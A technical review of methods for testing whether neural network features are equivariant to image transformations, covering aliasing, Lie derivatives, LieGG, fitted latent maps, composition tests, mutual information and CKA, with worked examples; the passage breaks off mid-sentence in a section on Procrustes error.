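Aliasing occurs when a grid of samples is too coarse to record a fine pattern, which then appears as a coarser one. Suppose eight evenly spaced pixels sample a wave with seven cycles across the image. Eight samples can represent at most four cycles, and the recorded values match those of a wave with one cycle.

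The false wave also moves incorrectly, shifting left seven times as far as the true wave shifts right. After a shift of half a pixel, or 1/16 of the image, the false wave has moved 7/16 of the image to the left instead of 1/16 to the right. That is half a cycle from where it should be, so every value has the wrong sign. After a shift of one pixel, it has moved 7/8 to the left, which looks the same as the correct shift of 1/8 to the right. Tests that shift a layer's input by whole pixels can therefore miss aliasing completely.

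Networks produce aliasing in two main ways. Downsampling halves the number of samples, so patterns that fitted the old grid may be too fine for the new one. Nonlinearities create new fine patterns. For example, squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, which appears to have only two when sampled at eight pixels. ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, has a similar effect.

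Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing alone produces a nonzero Lie derivative. For a one-dimensional image made of waves with n cycles and strength H_n, the squared error from a shift is

(2π)² Σ_n H_n² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where Alias(n) is the number of cycles that the samples appear to show, negative if the wave moves the wrong way. Waves that fit the grid contribute nothing. The seven-cycle wave has Alias(7) = −1, so its factor is (−8)² = 64.

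The theorem shows that aliasing is sufficient to break equivariance, but not that it is the main cause in real networks. A better test is to remove the aliasing. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) did this with XCiT, a transformer whose attention is already equivariant to shifts, by filtering out fine patterns before each downsampling step and computing nonlinearities at a higher resolution. They compared the modified model with the original and with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which chooses the sampling grid based on the image's content and guarantees consistency only for whole-pixel shifts. Consistency here is the percentage of images whose predicted class stays the same after a random shift that wraps around the image's edges.

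| XCiT-Small version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

In a smaller version of the model, half-pixel consistency rose from 82.0% to 98.7%. These results support the aliasing explanation, especially because APS, which leaves the aliasing in place, did much worse on half-pixel shifts. However, Michaeli and Soudry also replaced the normalisation layers and removed the positional encoding, which marks each patch's position in a transformer. Both of the original components can break equivariance without aliasing. Their component-by-component tests reported only accuracy, so they don't show how much each change improved consistency. Training the alias-free model took 487 hours instead of 69.

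Even perfect consistency on wrap-around shifts has limited practical value. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues reached 100% consistency for four transformers by adapting the models' sampling to the image (*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, 2023). But a real camera movement brings new content into the frame at one edge and removes it at the other. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that a method with 100% consistency on wrap-around shifts can still fail on a realistic one-pixel shift.

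### Accuracy, scale and training

To find out what makes networks more or less equivariant, Gruver and colleagues tested 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-based models, on small translations, rotations and shears. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors for all three transformations. They also did better on two tests with larger shifts, which measured whether the predicted class stays the same after a shift of 10 pixels and how much the output changes under random shifts of up to 5 pixels.

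Adding Blur-Pool, a filter that reduces aliasing during downsampling, lowered the equivariance error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, larger datasets and better training recipes lowered it more. One of these recipes relied heavily on CutMix and Mixup (which blends two images), neither of which has an obvious connection to equivariance. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in their training data.

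In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on handwritten digits at random orientations. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, while the error rates of six architectures with built-in rotation symmetry ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%. Training can therefore produce competitive accuracy on a task where rotation invariance clearly helps, although accuracy measures that invariance only indirectly.

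The relationship between LEE and accuracy may partly reflect confidence. In a two-class model, the probability p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the score from which the network computes it. This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the scores respond equally to a rotation, the squared error is nearly 600 times smaller for the confident prediction. More accurate models could have a lower LEE simply because they are more confident. Also measuring how much the scores change, divided by the typical distance between different images' scores, would help separate the effect of confidence from greater invariance.

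A low error can also come from a general lack of sensitivity. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that training a network to minimise its invariance error makes it less sensitive to any change in the input, not only to the intended transformation. Measuring the response to random changes of the same size is a useful control. If that response is just as low, the network has learned nothing specific about rotation.

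### Are transformers more equivariant than convolutional networks?

Gruver and colleagues report that transformers are often more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks after training, even though only convolution has this symmetry built in. But they found no significant difference between the two types when they compared models of equal accuracy, so any advantage for transformers seems to be linked to their higher accuracy. Bruintjes and colleagues, by contrast, found that convolutional networks had more equivariant features in the early and middle layers.

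These findings are compatible because later layers can remove errors that earlier ones make. Suppose a feature map (3, 0, 0, 0) should become (0, 3, 0, 0) when the image shifts by one position, but a network produces (0, 0, 1, 2) instead. The error measured at this layer is large, but if the next step averages over positions, all three maps give 0.75 and the error disappears. Later layers can also amplify a small early error enough to change the prediction.

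Bruintjes and colleagues shifted images by 1 to 32 whole pixels, while LEE measures the response to shifts far smaller than a pixel. A nonlinearity that acts on each pixel separately is exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts of its input, so their test misses some of the aliasing that LEE detects in convolutional networks.

The size of the shift can change how models rank, even when every test looks only at the output. Michaeli and Soudry searched for the most damaging shift within a given range. When they moved the cropping window by up to 6 pixels, a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models they tested. Within a range of one pixel, it did better than XCiT and two other transformers that borrow features from convolutional networks. The standard model was also about three times as large as these three, so its architecture may not explain the difference. Earlier,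 *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reported that transformers kept their accuracy about as well as convolutional networks when the cropping window moved by up to 16 pixels. That test measured overall accuracy at each shift, which hides the worst shift for each image.

### LieGG: recovering a network's symmetries

To calculate LEE, the tester has to specify a transformation in advance. In *LieGG*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) instead start with a trained network and solve for the transformations that leave its output unchanged. Their method needs the network's gradients and a set of data points, but no list of candidate transformations.

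Suppose the network F outputs one number. A small linear transformation moves each input x to x + tHx, where H is an unknown matrix called the generator. Applying the small step repeatedly builds up a full transformation, e^{tH}. The output changes at the rate

Σ_ij (∂F/∂x_i) H_ij x_j.

If F is invariant, this rate is zero for every data point, and each point gives one linear equation for the entries of H. Moskalev and colleagues stack these equations into the "network polarization matrix", with one row per data point and one column per entry of H. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions for H, each with a singular value. The squared singular value, divided by the number of data points, is the mean squared rate at which the output changes in that direction. A value near zero therefore means that the network hardly responds to the corresponding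 transformation.

Take F(x, y) = x² + y², which depends only on distance from the origin, and the data points (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the columns in the order H₁₁, H₁₂, H₂₁, H₂₂, the matrix is

| Data point | H₁₁ | H₁₂ | H₂₁ | H₂₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Its singular values are 4.47, 4, 2 and 0. The equations require H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 0 and H₁₂ = −H₂₁, so the method recovers the generator of rotations without the tester having to specify rotation in advance.

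Moskalev and colleagues derive two scores from this calculation. "Symmetry variance" is the smallest squared singular value divided by the number of data points, and measures how invariant the network is to the transformation it has learned best. "Symmetry bias" is the distance between the recovered generator and the nearest true one. For x² + 2y², the symmetry variance is still 0, but the recovered transformation moves points around an ellipse instead of a circle, so the symmetry bias is 0.32.

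A constant network also has a symmetry variance of 0, because its matrix contains only zeros. Looking at all the singular values reveals this kind of collapse, because a collapsed network has only small values, while a network with a specific symmetry has a few small values and some large ones.

A 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit has 784 inputs, so H would have 614,656 entries. Moskalev and colleagues therefore further restrict the method for images to linear transformations of the image plane, whose matrices have four entries and which include rotation, scaling and shearing but not translation. They also blur the images so that brightness varies smoothly between pixels.

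LieGG accurately recovered five-dimensional rotations from a network trained on a formula that those rotations leave unchanged. On rotated digits, it found approximate rotation in both a two-layer and a six-layer network. The transformation it found in the smaller network also included some scaling and shearing, and neither network was fully invariant. Across networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias. More accurate networks thus tended to have learned the symmetry better, but some equally accurate networks differed in how well they had learned it.

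Later work extends the approach. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) connects it to the Lie derivative and generalises it to nonlinear transformations. *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025) recovers rotation from the derivatives of a network trained on two-dimensional data.

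LieGG does not assume which transformation matters, but it does assume that the output should stay the same. If the output correctly rotates with the input, LieGG counts this as a failure. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this with an exactly equivariant network, where the symmetry variance was 0.00003 for the invariant output but 0.44 for features that rotated.

### From small turns to large ones

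A low LEE on upright photographs is weak evidence about how the model responds to them upside down. Suppose a unit outputs 1 while the triangle points within 80° of right, falls smoothly to 0 by 100°, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its Lie derivative at 0° is zero, but rotating the triangle by 180° changes the output from 1 to 0.

Measurements of very small rotations can guarantee equivariance to large ones only if they are taken at every orientation along the way. If the latent action preserves lengths, the error after a turn by θ radians is at most θ times the largest Lie derivative along the turn. If the derivative is zero for every input in every orientation, the network is exactly equivariant to all rotations. But checking this requires measuring the derivative on rotated images, which may look unlike the training data, and Gruver and colleagues found larger errors on images unlike the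 training data.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* compared image features before and after larger rotations. The cosine similarity between the original and rotated images' features fell as the angle grew for every encoder tested, most steeply for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested whether DINOv2's features could still be used to label the regions of a photograph after a transformation. The test transformed the photograph, moved the resulting features back to their original positions and applied a fixed linear probe. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 0.762 without a transformation and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but only 0.456 after a quarter turn. Some of this drop may come from wrongly assuming that the latent action only changes the features' positions. If the turn also changes their values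 in a regular way, moving them back doesn't undo that change, and a probe trained on upright images can't correct for it.

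## Fitting the transformation of the features

A tester can estimate the latent action from data, whereas the distance tests assume one. The tester computes the features of many images before and after a transformation g, fits a map M_g that predicts the features after g from those before it, and checks the map's predictions on new images.

### Lenc and Vedaldi's method

Lenc and Vedaldi fit a map of the form f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. They choose A and b to minimise the average prediction error on training images plus a penalty that favours simple matrices.

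They first tried this on HOG, a hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in each small cell of an image. Even for a block of 5 × 5 cells, A had about a million entries, and they had only 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted and did badly on a second set of 1,000 images. The best method allowed only five nonzero entries in each row of A. For a 180° turn, the correct A only reorders HOG's numbers. The sparse method found this A exactly, but ordinary least squares did not.

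For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi reduced the number of parameters by splitting the map into two steps. The first moves each feature vector to the position where the transformation would carry it. The second mixes the channels, using the same small filters at every position. In a longer version of the paper, they found that using only the first step in the early layers made the network much less accurate. A test that assumes each feature map only turns with the image would therefore miss much of these layers' equivariance.

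They also used the rest of the network to fit the map. They transformed an image, computed its features at one layer, applied a map meant to undo the transformation, and passed the result through the remaining layers. They then adjusted the map to reduce classification errors, keeping the network's weights fixed.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, misclassified. It misclassified 43% of the untransformed images.

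| Layer with the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | 90° turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No map | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Conv1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Conv2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Conv3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Conv4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Conv5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

A map in the first layer almost completely undoes the 90° turn. In the fifth layer, it recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Horizontal flips need no map because the network already tolerates them. Lenc and Vedaldi write that the same is true of scaling, but a map clearly improves their results for scaling. In the longer paper, they found that fully connected layers and layers with low spatial resolution were generally harder to map.

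The fitted maps also show which channels are invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi counted a channel as approximately invariant if they could predict it from itself alone without making the classification much worse. In the fifth layer, this was true of 255 of the 256 channels for horizontal flips, but only 56 for 90° turns.

From the third layer onwards, maps fitted to the features had smaller feature errors but caused more misclassifications than maps fitted to the classification task. Distance weights every direction in feature space equally, while the later layers may depend on only a few. A map fitted to the task only has to produce features that the later layers classify correctly, so good accuracy doesn't prove that it reproduces the features of the transformed image.

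In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) repeated the experiment on newer networks. After moving the feature vectors to their new positions, they applied one linear map at every position and compared it with more flexible maps, including a four-layer transformer. The linear map was often nearly as good as the transformer for ConvNeXt and SwinV2, which learned from labelled images, but less consistently so for DINOv3, which learned without labels. If a linear map fits poorly and a flexible map predicts new images much better, the features follow a nonlinear rule. Krey and colleagues limit their conclusions to prediction and did not test whether the maps for different rotations form a consistent family.

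### Dividing the error by the movement

A small prediction error could mean that the map is accurate or that the features hardly moved. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, separate these cases by dividing the error for each pair of images by the distance between their features:

r_g = mean of ‖f(x) − M′_g f(gx)‖ / ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖.

Their map M′_g goes from the transformed image back to the original. A ratio of 0 means perfect prediction. A map that copies its input scores exactly 1, so the ratio can also reveal learned predictors that collapse to the identity.

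For the triangle's weighted sum m and a 90° turn, the fitted map multiplies by −i to undo the turn, and the ratio is 0. If an encoder instead outputs the sorted radii plus a little random noise, the raw prediction error is tiny because the features barely move. But all of that movement is noise, which no map can predict, so the ratio computed across many objects is close to 1. The ratio distinguishes predictable movement from near-invariance. Without the noise, the ratio is undefined (0/0).

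Jayaraman and Grauman trained a network on photographs of 25 toys so that each camera movement would have a predictable effect on the features. The ratio was 0.03 for the movements used in training and 0.04 for diagonal combinations of them. A network trained to give neighbouring views similar features had ratios of 0.38 and 0.45. They fitted the maps on one set of images and computed the ratios on another, but split the images at random, so the same toys could appear in both sets. When they also trained the networks to recognise the toys, the best ratios rose to 0.58 and 0.65.

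*Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (Bhardwaj, McClinton and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar ratio, with a forward map that also takes the transformation's parameters as input. An ordinary image classifier scored 0.98 for both crops and colour changes, so the map was hardly better than copying the original features. Training for equivariance lowered the ratios to 0.47 for crops and 0.66 for colour changes. The form of the map limits what these ratios show. It multiplies the features by one fixed matrix and adds an offset that depends on the parameters. The matrix has to be close to the identity so that the features stay the same when the image does, which means a given crop shifts every image's features by about the same amount. Such a map could not describe m, which a rotation shifts by different amounts for different objects.

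The ratio of prediction error to feature movement becomes unstable when the features barely move. Suppose the prediction error is 0.1 for each of ten pairs, and the features move by 1 in nine of them and by 0.01 in the tenth. The first nine ratios are 0.1 and the last is 10, so the average ratio is 1.09. Dividing the average error by the average movement gives 0.11. Near-symmetric objects can easily cause this problem, since half a turn of a rectangle should not move its features at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that maximising the movement during training pushed the features apart too strongly and destabilised training.

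A low ratio doesn't show how much of the representation depends on pose, either. An encoder that outputs an object's size and 0.001m has a ratio of 0, although pose accounts for almost none of the distance between objects. The tester should therefore also report the normalised invariance error, which compares the movement with those distances.

### What a good fit can hide

Even a linear map can act as a lookup table for random codes. If 1,000 images and their rotated versions each have a random list of 1,000 numbers, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can almost always map the first set to the second exactly, but its predictions for a new image will be useless. The map should therefore be tested on images of new objects, because different views of an object used in the fit may have similar features.

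Lenc and Vedaldi ran a demanding version of this test. They fitted maps on general photographs without cats, then used them to estimate the rotation of cat faces. They computed the features once and applied a map for each candidate angle, instead of recomputing the features each time. On randomly rotated faces, the average error with third-layer features was 15.0° using the maps and 13.2° using recomputed features. With fifth-layer features, the errors were 17.4° and 12.9°. Always guessing the same angle gave an error of 86.9°, so the maps clearly transferred to cats, at least in part.

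Even on new objects, a ratio well below 1 can be meaningless. For a 90° turn, a map that ignores its input and always predicts 0, the average of m over a full turn, has an error of 1.17. The features move by 1.66, so the ratio is 0.71. The same map's ratio is 0.5 for a 180° turn and 5.7 for a 10° turn, so the score of a useless map depends on the angle. Fitting a second map to shuffled pairs gives the right chance baseline for each transformation. If there are too few images to fit a map reliably, a score that doesn't require one may be better.

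### Do the maps compose?

Two 90° turns make a 180° turn, so if the maps describe a latent action, applying M₉₀ twice should have the same effect as applying M₁₈₀. Fitting a separate map for each angle doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose an encoder represents triangles as points in the plane. A point's distance from the origin depends on the triangle's size, and its direction depends on the triangle's pose. For poses of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the directions are 0°, 30°, 180° and 200°. A tester uses only triangles that start at 0° and fits one rotation of the features, M₉₀, for turning the triangle by 90° and another, M₁₈₀, for turning it by 180°. M₉₀ turns the features by 30° and M₁₈₀ turns them by 180°. Both maps predict the features exactly for triangles of any size that start at 0°, including new ones. But applying M₉₀ twice turns the features by 60° instead of 180°.

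The composition test measures this discrepancy:

E_comp = mean of ‖M_g M_h f(x) − f(ghx)‖ / mean of ‖f(x) − f(ghx)‖.

In this example it is 0.87, although both maps have an error of 0 when tested separately. Comparing predictions is safer than comparing M_gM_h with M_gh, because the matrices can differ in directions in which the features have no component.

The doubled-angle code m²/|m| passes the composition test. The fitted maps multiply the code by these numbers:

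| Turn | Code for the triangle | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.17 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.17i | i |
| 90° | −1.17 | −1 |
| 135° | −1.17i | −i |
| 180° | 1.17 | 1 |

Two 45° turns give i × i = −1, the multiplier for 90°. A 45° turn and a 90° turn give i × (−1) = −i, the multiplier for 135°. In general, e^{2iθ}e^{2iφ} = e^{2i(θ+φ)}, so the maps always compose, even though 0° and 180° have the same multiplier. An invariant encoder also passes this composition test, since all its maps are the identity. The tester should therefore also check that different turns have different maps.

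Testing new angles can reveal further problems, because more than one rule may fit the angles already measured. Suppose the tester measures only quarter turns and finds that each one multiplies the features by −1. The features might be turning twice as fast as the object or six times as fast, since 6 × 90° = 540°, which is equivalent to 180°. A 45° turn distinguishes the two, because it multiplies the features by i in the first case and −i in the second. To predict the features at a new angle, the tester needs a rule that connects the maps for different angles, such as applying the map for one small turn repeatedly.

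Applying a map repeatedly also magnifies small errors. If a map for a 10° turn is correct except that it shrinks the features by 2%, its movement ratio is only 0.11, but after 36 steps, a full turn, the features have lost about half their length. Such shrinkage is a realistic concern because Krey and colleagues found that both their linear and transformer maps underestimated large movements.

Jayaraman and Grauman argue that their maps should compose, which would be true if each map were exact. But they fitted a new map for each diagonal movement, so their low error on these movements doesn't test the product of the original maps.

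Dinh and Deny (2026) rely on composition directly in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*. They trained an encoder, a classifier and a single matrix φ for a 36° turn on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72° in either direction, then used powers of φ to cover the remaining angles. A penalty on ‖φ⁷⁰ − I‖ pushed φ⁷⁰, which represents seven full turns, towards the identity. Classification accuracy stayed nearly flat across all ten angles, whereas the same network without φ was much less accurate outside the training range. The method also worked for most unseen combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. They caution that no theory predicts how far beyond its training range such a map remains valid, and that they tested only simple images.

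Researchers also use composition tests outside vision. *From Symmetry to Invariance* (2026) trains a model to apply an algebraic transformation that returns an input to itself after three applications. It tests two and three applications on 56 inputs held out from training. *BRo-JEPA* (2026) instead fixes the latent action as a set of rotations, which represent arithmetic modulo 10 on images of digits. Rotations compose automatically, so the test only has to check whether the encoder maps each digit to the position given by the rotations. For operations absent from training, accuracy ranged from 94.2% to 99.4%.

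### Learning an action without knowing the transformation

All these methods need to know which transformation links each pair of images, or at least its size. Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, need only groups of pairs that share the same unknown transformation. Each training step has three parts:

1. Encode the pairs and use least squares to find the matrix that best maps the "before" features to the "after" features.
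2. Apply this matrix to the features of a further image that was not used in the fit.
3. Train the encoder so that the result is closer to the correct transformed image than to thousands of wrong ones.

The encoder therefore has to produce features for which a map fitted to some images also works for others. Including wrong answers among the candidates prevents collapse, since constant features would make all the candidates equally close.

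Schmidt and colleagues prove that this can recover the true action up to a change of coordinates. Suppose each image comes from a hidden vector z, and each transformation g multiplies z by an invertible matrix R(g). If the model fits the data perfectly, its features are Lz for some invertible matrix L, and its fitted maps are L R(g) L⁻¹. These maps compose, because the inner L⁻¹ and L cancel:

L R(g) L⁻¹ · L R(h) L⁻¹ = L R(gh) L⁻¹.

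The matrix L remains unknown and can stretch a circular orbit into an ellipse, so lengths and angles in the feature space may not be meaningful. But L doesn't change the eigenvalues of R(g), which show how fast each part of the features rotates. The theorem also rules out the doubled-angle code if m is the true hidden vector, since that code is not a linear function of m.

The proof assumes that different hidden vectors always produce different images, that the transformation acts without noise, and that the data are varied enough. Photographs of solid objects violate the first assumption if the hidden vector also describes sides that the camera cannot see.

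On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the method recovered both the hidden vectors and the effects of unseen transformations almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). On images of simple shapes that rotate and shift, the correct transformed image was among the five nearest to the prediction, out of 20,000 candidates, 99.9% of the time. But the features identified the shape and size of the object only 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for a method that learns invariant features. The fits also needed about six to eight times as many pairs as the theory requires.

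### When a fixed action misses its target

Another approach is to choose the latent action in advance and train the encoder to follow it. *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* (Kim, Hahm et al., 2026) trained an encoder f to make the rotated features, ρ(g)f(x), match the features of the rotated object, f(gx), where ρ(g) is a standard set of rotation matrices. The match was only approximate, and the error grew with the angle of rotation.

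They attribute the gap partly to aliasing and partly to pairs of inputs that have the same features before the turn but different features after it, in which case no latent action exists.

Their remedy is to keep ρ(g) as a first approximation and train a second network to correct it with flow matching. This network learns a velocity at each point on the straight line from ρ(g)f(x) to f(gx). The correction starts at ρ(g)f(x) and follows these velocities to a new point. On unseen objects from ModelNet10-SO(3), a set of rendered 3D models, it reduced the error in the features' rotation from 0.175 to 0.043. The squared distance to the correct features fell by only 43%, which means much of the mismatch was not a simple error of angle. For handwritten digits rotated in the plane, where no hidden side comes into view, the rotation error was only 0.0032 before the correction and 0.0030 after.

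The correction improves prediction but makes the latent action harder to interpret. If c is the correction, the full map for a turn g is c∘ρ(g). The matrices ρ(g) compose exactly, but the corrected maps may not, because one large turn applies c once and two smaller turns apply it twice. The correction is also deterministic, so if two objects have identical features before a turn, it cannot predict different features for them afterward.

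## Similarity scores that leave the latent action unspecified

Assuming the wrong latent action can make an exactly equivariant network look non-equivariant. Fitting the right one takes a lot of data and requires a new map for every layer and transformation. A third option is to compare the original and transformed features as whole sets. If a latent action exists, the two sets must share certain properties, which the tester can check without knowing the action.

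### Mutual information

If f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), then f(x) determines f(gx), and the inverse action recovers f(x) from f(gx). Schlesinger and colleagues base a test called MIME on this fact.

The test uses entropy. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of Y. The conditional entropy H(Y′|Y) is the number of bits it still takes to specify Y′ once Y is known. The difference, I(Y; Y′) = H(Y′) − H(Y′|Y), is the mutual information, and its normalised version is

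NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

Let Y be the features of a randomly chosen input and Y′ the features of its transformed version. If the encoder is equivariant, Y and Y′ determine each other, so both conditional entropies are 0 and the normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1. If the NMI is below 1, the encoder is not equivariant to that transformation.

The horizontal part of m, for example, is 1.17, 0, −1.17 and 0 when the triangle points right, up, left and down. Half a turn changes the sign of each value, so the old value determines the new one and NMI is 1. A quarter turn gives 0, −1.17, 0 and 1.17, so an old value of 0 can become either −1.17 or 1.17, depending on whether the triangle pointed up or down. If the four poses are equally likely, the old and new values each have an entropy of 1.5 bits, their mutual information is 1 bit and NMI is 0.67.

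The Sobel-X filter follows the same pattern. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it and the Laplacian to all 65,536 possible black-and-white 4 × 4-pixel images. They reduced each filter's output to two levels and summed the values in each quadrant before computing NMI.

| Turn | Sobel-X | Laplacian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 0.195 | 1 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1 |

The 180° result is the main attraction of the method, since Sobel-X passes even though the tester never specified the change of sign.

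An NMI of 1 is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. The horizontal part of m passes at 180° and fails at 90°, so a tester has to check every transformation. Even a perfect score for every transformation and every possible input guarantees only that some rule exists, and that rule could be a lookup table. The random code numbers from the first section would pass, and so would any invariant encoder that distinguishes at least two objects. For a constant encoder, both entropies are 0, so NMI is 0/0.

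The test also fails when features take many different values. If every input has its own value, that value identifies the input and so whatever it is paired with. Shuffled pairs then share as much information as real ones. With the unfiltered 4 × 4 images, real and shuffled pairs both shared 16 bits. The Laplacian's full output had 45,707 distinct values, and shuffled pairs shared 14.4 bits. Adding up the quadrants reduced these to 486 values, and shuffled pairs then shared 0.8 bits, compared with 7.3 for real pairs.

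Rounding or grouping the values therefore makes the test work again, but the grouping has to be compatible with the transformation. Quadrant sums are compatible because a quarter turn only rearranges the quadrants. For the hidden features of a real network, choosing a suitable grouping would require knowing something about the latent action. *Towards Information Theory-Based Discovery of Equivariances* also develops its theory for discrete data, including a "soft" form of equivariance for symmetries that hold only partly.

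### Centred kernel alignment

For continuous features, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing different networks. To test equivariance, the tester compares one network's features before and after a transformation:

1. Run the network on n inputs and on their transformed versions. Put the features in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input.
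2. Subtract the average from each column.
3. Compute the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives a table of how similar the inputs are to each other. Do the same for Y.
4. Treat each table as one long vector and find the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The result simplifies to

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

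If the latent action is an orthogonal matrix Q, the dot product of two transformed feature vectors is (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v, so the two tables of dot products are identical and CKA is 1. A lower score rules out an orthogonal latent action. Schlesinger and colleagues call this test CKALE. The weighted sum m scores 1 on the triangle's four poses, and so does the doubled-angle code, which failed the earlier test that assumed e^{iθ}. The horizontal part of m scores 1 for half a turn and 0 for a quarter turn.

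CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scaling. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score ignoring every invertible linear map would be useless for wide layers. If n inputs have linearly independent features, some invertible matrix can turn those features into any other linearly independent set, so the score would have to give all these representations the same value. A fitted linear map can act as a lookup table for the same reason.

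Because of this restriction, CKA can fall even when the features follow an exact linear rule. If an encoder stores the horizontal part of m at twice its normal size, the rule remains exact, but CKA for a quarter turn falls from 1 to 0.47. At ten times the normal size, CKA falls to 0.02. Storing 100 copies of the horizontal part has the same effect as multiplying it by ten, because both add the same amount to every dot product. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA towards zero between representations that otherwise match exactly.

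A linear action of a compact group always becomes orthogonal in suitable coordinates, but a trained network may not use those coordinates. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that networks trained with augmentation approximately use them. They add that any deviations from this should largely cancel when they compare two networks with the same architecture. This seems optimistic, since augmentation could also change how strongly a network weights its features.

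### Relabelled and nonlinear features

CKA can also miss a latent action that isn't linear. The random codes for the triangle's four poses were 17, 3, 88 and 41, and a quarter turn changes them to 3, 88, 41 and 17. NMI is 1, but CKA is 0.05. Schlesinger and colleagues similarly swapped the labels of the Laplacian's outputs at random. This lost no information and NMI stayed at 1, but CKA fell to near the level of shuffled pairs.

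They count this as a failure of CKA. But the low score may be more useful than NMI's perfect one to anyone hoping to interpret the latent space, because the relabelled outputs follow no rule other than a lookup table.

A less extreme rule is nonlinear but still has some structure. Schlesinger and colleagues combined linear features with squared ones, which are common in real networks, for example in attention scores. The combination lost no information, so the Laplacian remained exactly equivariant, but no matrix could describe its latent action. Linear CKA was 0.74 for the Laplacian and 0.007 for Sobel-X, which separated the two filters clearly, although 0.74 doesn't look like the score of an exactly equivariant representation. Fitted linear maps and rotations left errors of about 0.7, where 0 is perfect.

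### What a high CKA can hide

Features with high variance dominate CKA. Suppose one feature stores an object's size and has a variance of 1, while a second has a variance of 0.01 and changes at random when the object turns. Over many objects, CKA between the representations before and after the turn is 1/(1 + 0.0001), or 0.9999, even though the only feature that responds to pose does so at random. A score near 1 may therefore mean only that the network distinguishes objects well. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations.

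Aliasing is a realistic example of damage that CKA can miss. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated 256 images of digits by about 115° and measured the features of a steerable network, whose true latent action they knew. Keeping only some of the positions in each feature map raised the equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring the maps first reduced it to 0.153. CKA was 0.9994, 0.9995 and 0.9989 in the three cases, so it didn't reflect these changes in error. Shuffled pairs scored about 0.07 or less, so the high values weren't due to chance. The aliasing changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact.

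CKA can also be high by chance when there are too few inputs. Random feature vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two unrelated sets produce similar tables of dot products. For n inputs and p independent random features, the standard formula gives about p/(n + p). With 64 inputs and 1,000 features, this is 0.94. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. Schlesinger and colleagues use an unbiased version and also report the score for shuffled pairs.

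Even with these precautions, a difference in CKA may not reflect a difference in what the network does. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the score can often change considerably without a substantial change in a model's behaviour. A related paper, *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, attributes part of this to outliers. A few inputs with very large feature vectors can dominate the tables of dot products.

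### Procrustes error and composition

Another test for an orthogonal latent action is to find the rotation that best matches the two sets of features, then measure the remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes error. This involves fitting a map, but the best rotation has an exact formula, so no training is necessary.

Gupta, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, used this test on networks trained to rotate their features when an image changes. Let the columns of F be the features of the original images and those of F_g the features of the changed images. The error is

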